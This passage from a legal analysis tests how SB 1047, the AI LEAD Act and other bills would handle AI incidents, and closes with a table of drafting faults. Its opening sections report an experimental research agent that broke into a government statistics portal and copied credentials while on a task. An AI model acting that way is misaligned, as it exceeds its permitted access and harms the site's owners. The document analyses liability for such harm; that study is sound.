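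Under SB 1047, much depends on whether the portal breach happened during training or ordinary use. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk, and its duty to assess a model and install safeguards before using it, did not apply to a use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model. Albanese described a research team using a model to look into public spending on medicines, which sounds like ordinary use. OpenAI says the question was one of many it assigns to train its models to find public information. If that is right, the exemption probably applies. An attorney general could reply that evaluating a poorly safeguarded model on the live internet is not "reasonable", but the bill applies that word only to evaluation, not to training.

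The duties that began before training had no such exemption. Letting an experimental agent operate on other people's websites might breach the catch-all duty to take "other appropriate measures" against catastrophic risk, if the attorney general could show that an agent that would break into a statistics portal might also break into a power station. The small amount of actual damage would not then prevent a fine, because the bill allowed one for any violation that caused harm to property or "theft or misappropriation of property", however small the loss. It is less clear whether copied credentials count as stolen property.

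SB 1047 also required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it. If OpenAI knew by 12 August, its report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. But an incident counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, and a breach that ended in June may reveal a danger without increasing it. The bill also didn't require developers to tell the victim.

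The AI LEAD Act's main test for careless design would probably defeat the agency's case, because OpenAI never sold or distributed the model. The agency's side could avoid that test by showing that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill doesn't define. Gibson reports that OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. American rules of evidence generally don't allow later improvements as proof of carelessness, but would allow them as proof that the precautions were feasible if OpenAI disputed that.

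The Senate duty could suit this incident best, since the commerce secretary would not have to wait for an injury before acting. But the secretary would have had little reason to ask about a breach that OpenAI did not notice until August. Rozen also describes auditors testing companies' "products", a word that might exclude an experimental model.

### When one death depends on 99 others

Under the strict-liability bill, 100 separate deaths count as catastrophic harm if they result from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any 12 months. The teenager's family would therefore have a claim only if the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths in the same period. A claim that failed because there had been too few deaths could become valid if another person died later in that period.

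The deaths need not have anything in common. A suicide, a fatal medication error and a fatal car crash would all count if the same company's models caused them. The family would also have to prove that the models caused the other deaths, using other people's medical records and conversations. Confidential settlements would make this even harder.

The bill aims to compensate victims of catastrophes, and a product that kills 100 people a year could reasonably be called catastrophic even if it kills them one at a time. A rule that counted only deaths from the same defect would fit that reasoning better. The AI LEAD Act is much simpler to apply to a single suicide, because the family has to prove only what happened to their son. They could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have directed him to a crisis line. The act defines design to include training and testing, so they could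 also rely on the developer's failure to test long conversations.

### How to recognise the same faults in a new bill

The grid attack exposes another fault in the AI LEAD Act. The Act's definition of a claimant includes companies and government bodies, and the heading of its main section refers to "harm to business or consumer". But in the U.S. Senate text, the section on lawsuits lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The power company that lost most of the $600 million is none of these, and a hospital or state agency would have the same problem. A court might let the company sue because of the definition, but the developer would first ask it to dismiss the case. An attorney general can recover damages only "on behalf of individuals", plus any other relief that the attorney general "may consider to be appropriate". That phrase seems to let the attorney general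 choose the remedy, whereas SB 1047 left that decision to the court.

The faults in the table below are easy to miss on a first reading, but each has a sign readers can look for.

| Fault | Sign in the text | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A modified model falls between two definitions | The definitions of a new model and of a derivative both require a minimum cost | Define a derivative as any modified copy that is not a new model |
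| The duty misses harm during development | "At the time of sale or distribution", or an exemption for training | Apply the duty to internal use and to training with access to outside systems |
| Some victims cannot sue | "Person" in the definitions but "individual" in the section on lawsuits | Use the same word in both |
| An adjective replaces a measurable floor | "Significant" in one clause, next to dollar figures in others | Specify how many people must be affected and for how long |
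| Unrelated injuries add up to a catastrophe | "Cumulative" or "any twelve-month period", with no mention of a common cause | Count only injuries from the same defect |
| An important term has no meaning | A term in the liability section that is missing from the definitions | Check every such term before introducing the bill |
| Developers can keep a near miss to themselves | A duty to report only incidents that "increase" risk | Add incidents that reveal a risk, and require notice to the victim |
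| The enforcer doesn't know when to act | An official "may request" proof, but developers have no duty to report incidents | Require incident reports as well |
| The penalty is impossible to predict | "Civil penalties" with no amount or formula, as in the AI LEAD Act | Set a maximum linked to revenue or to the saving from carelessness |
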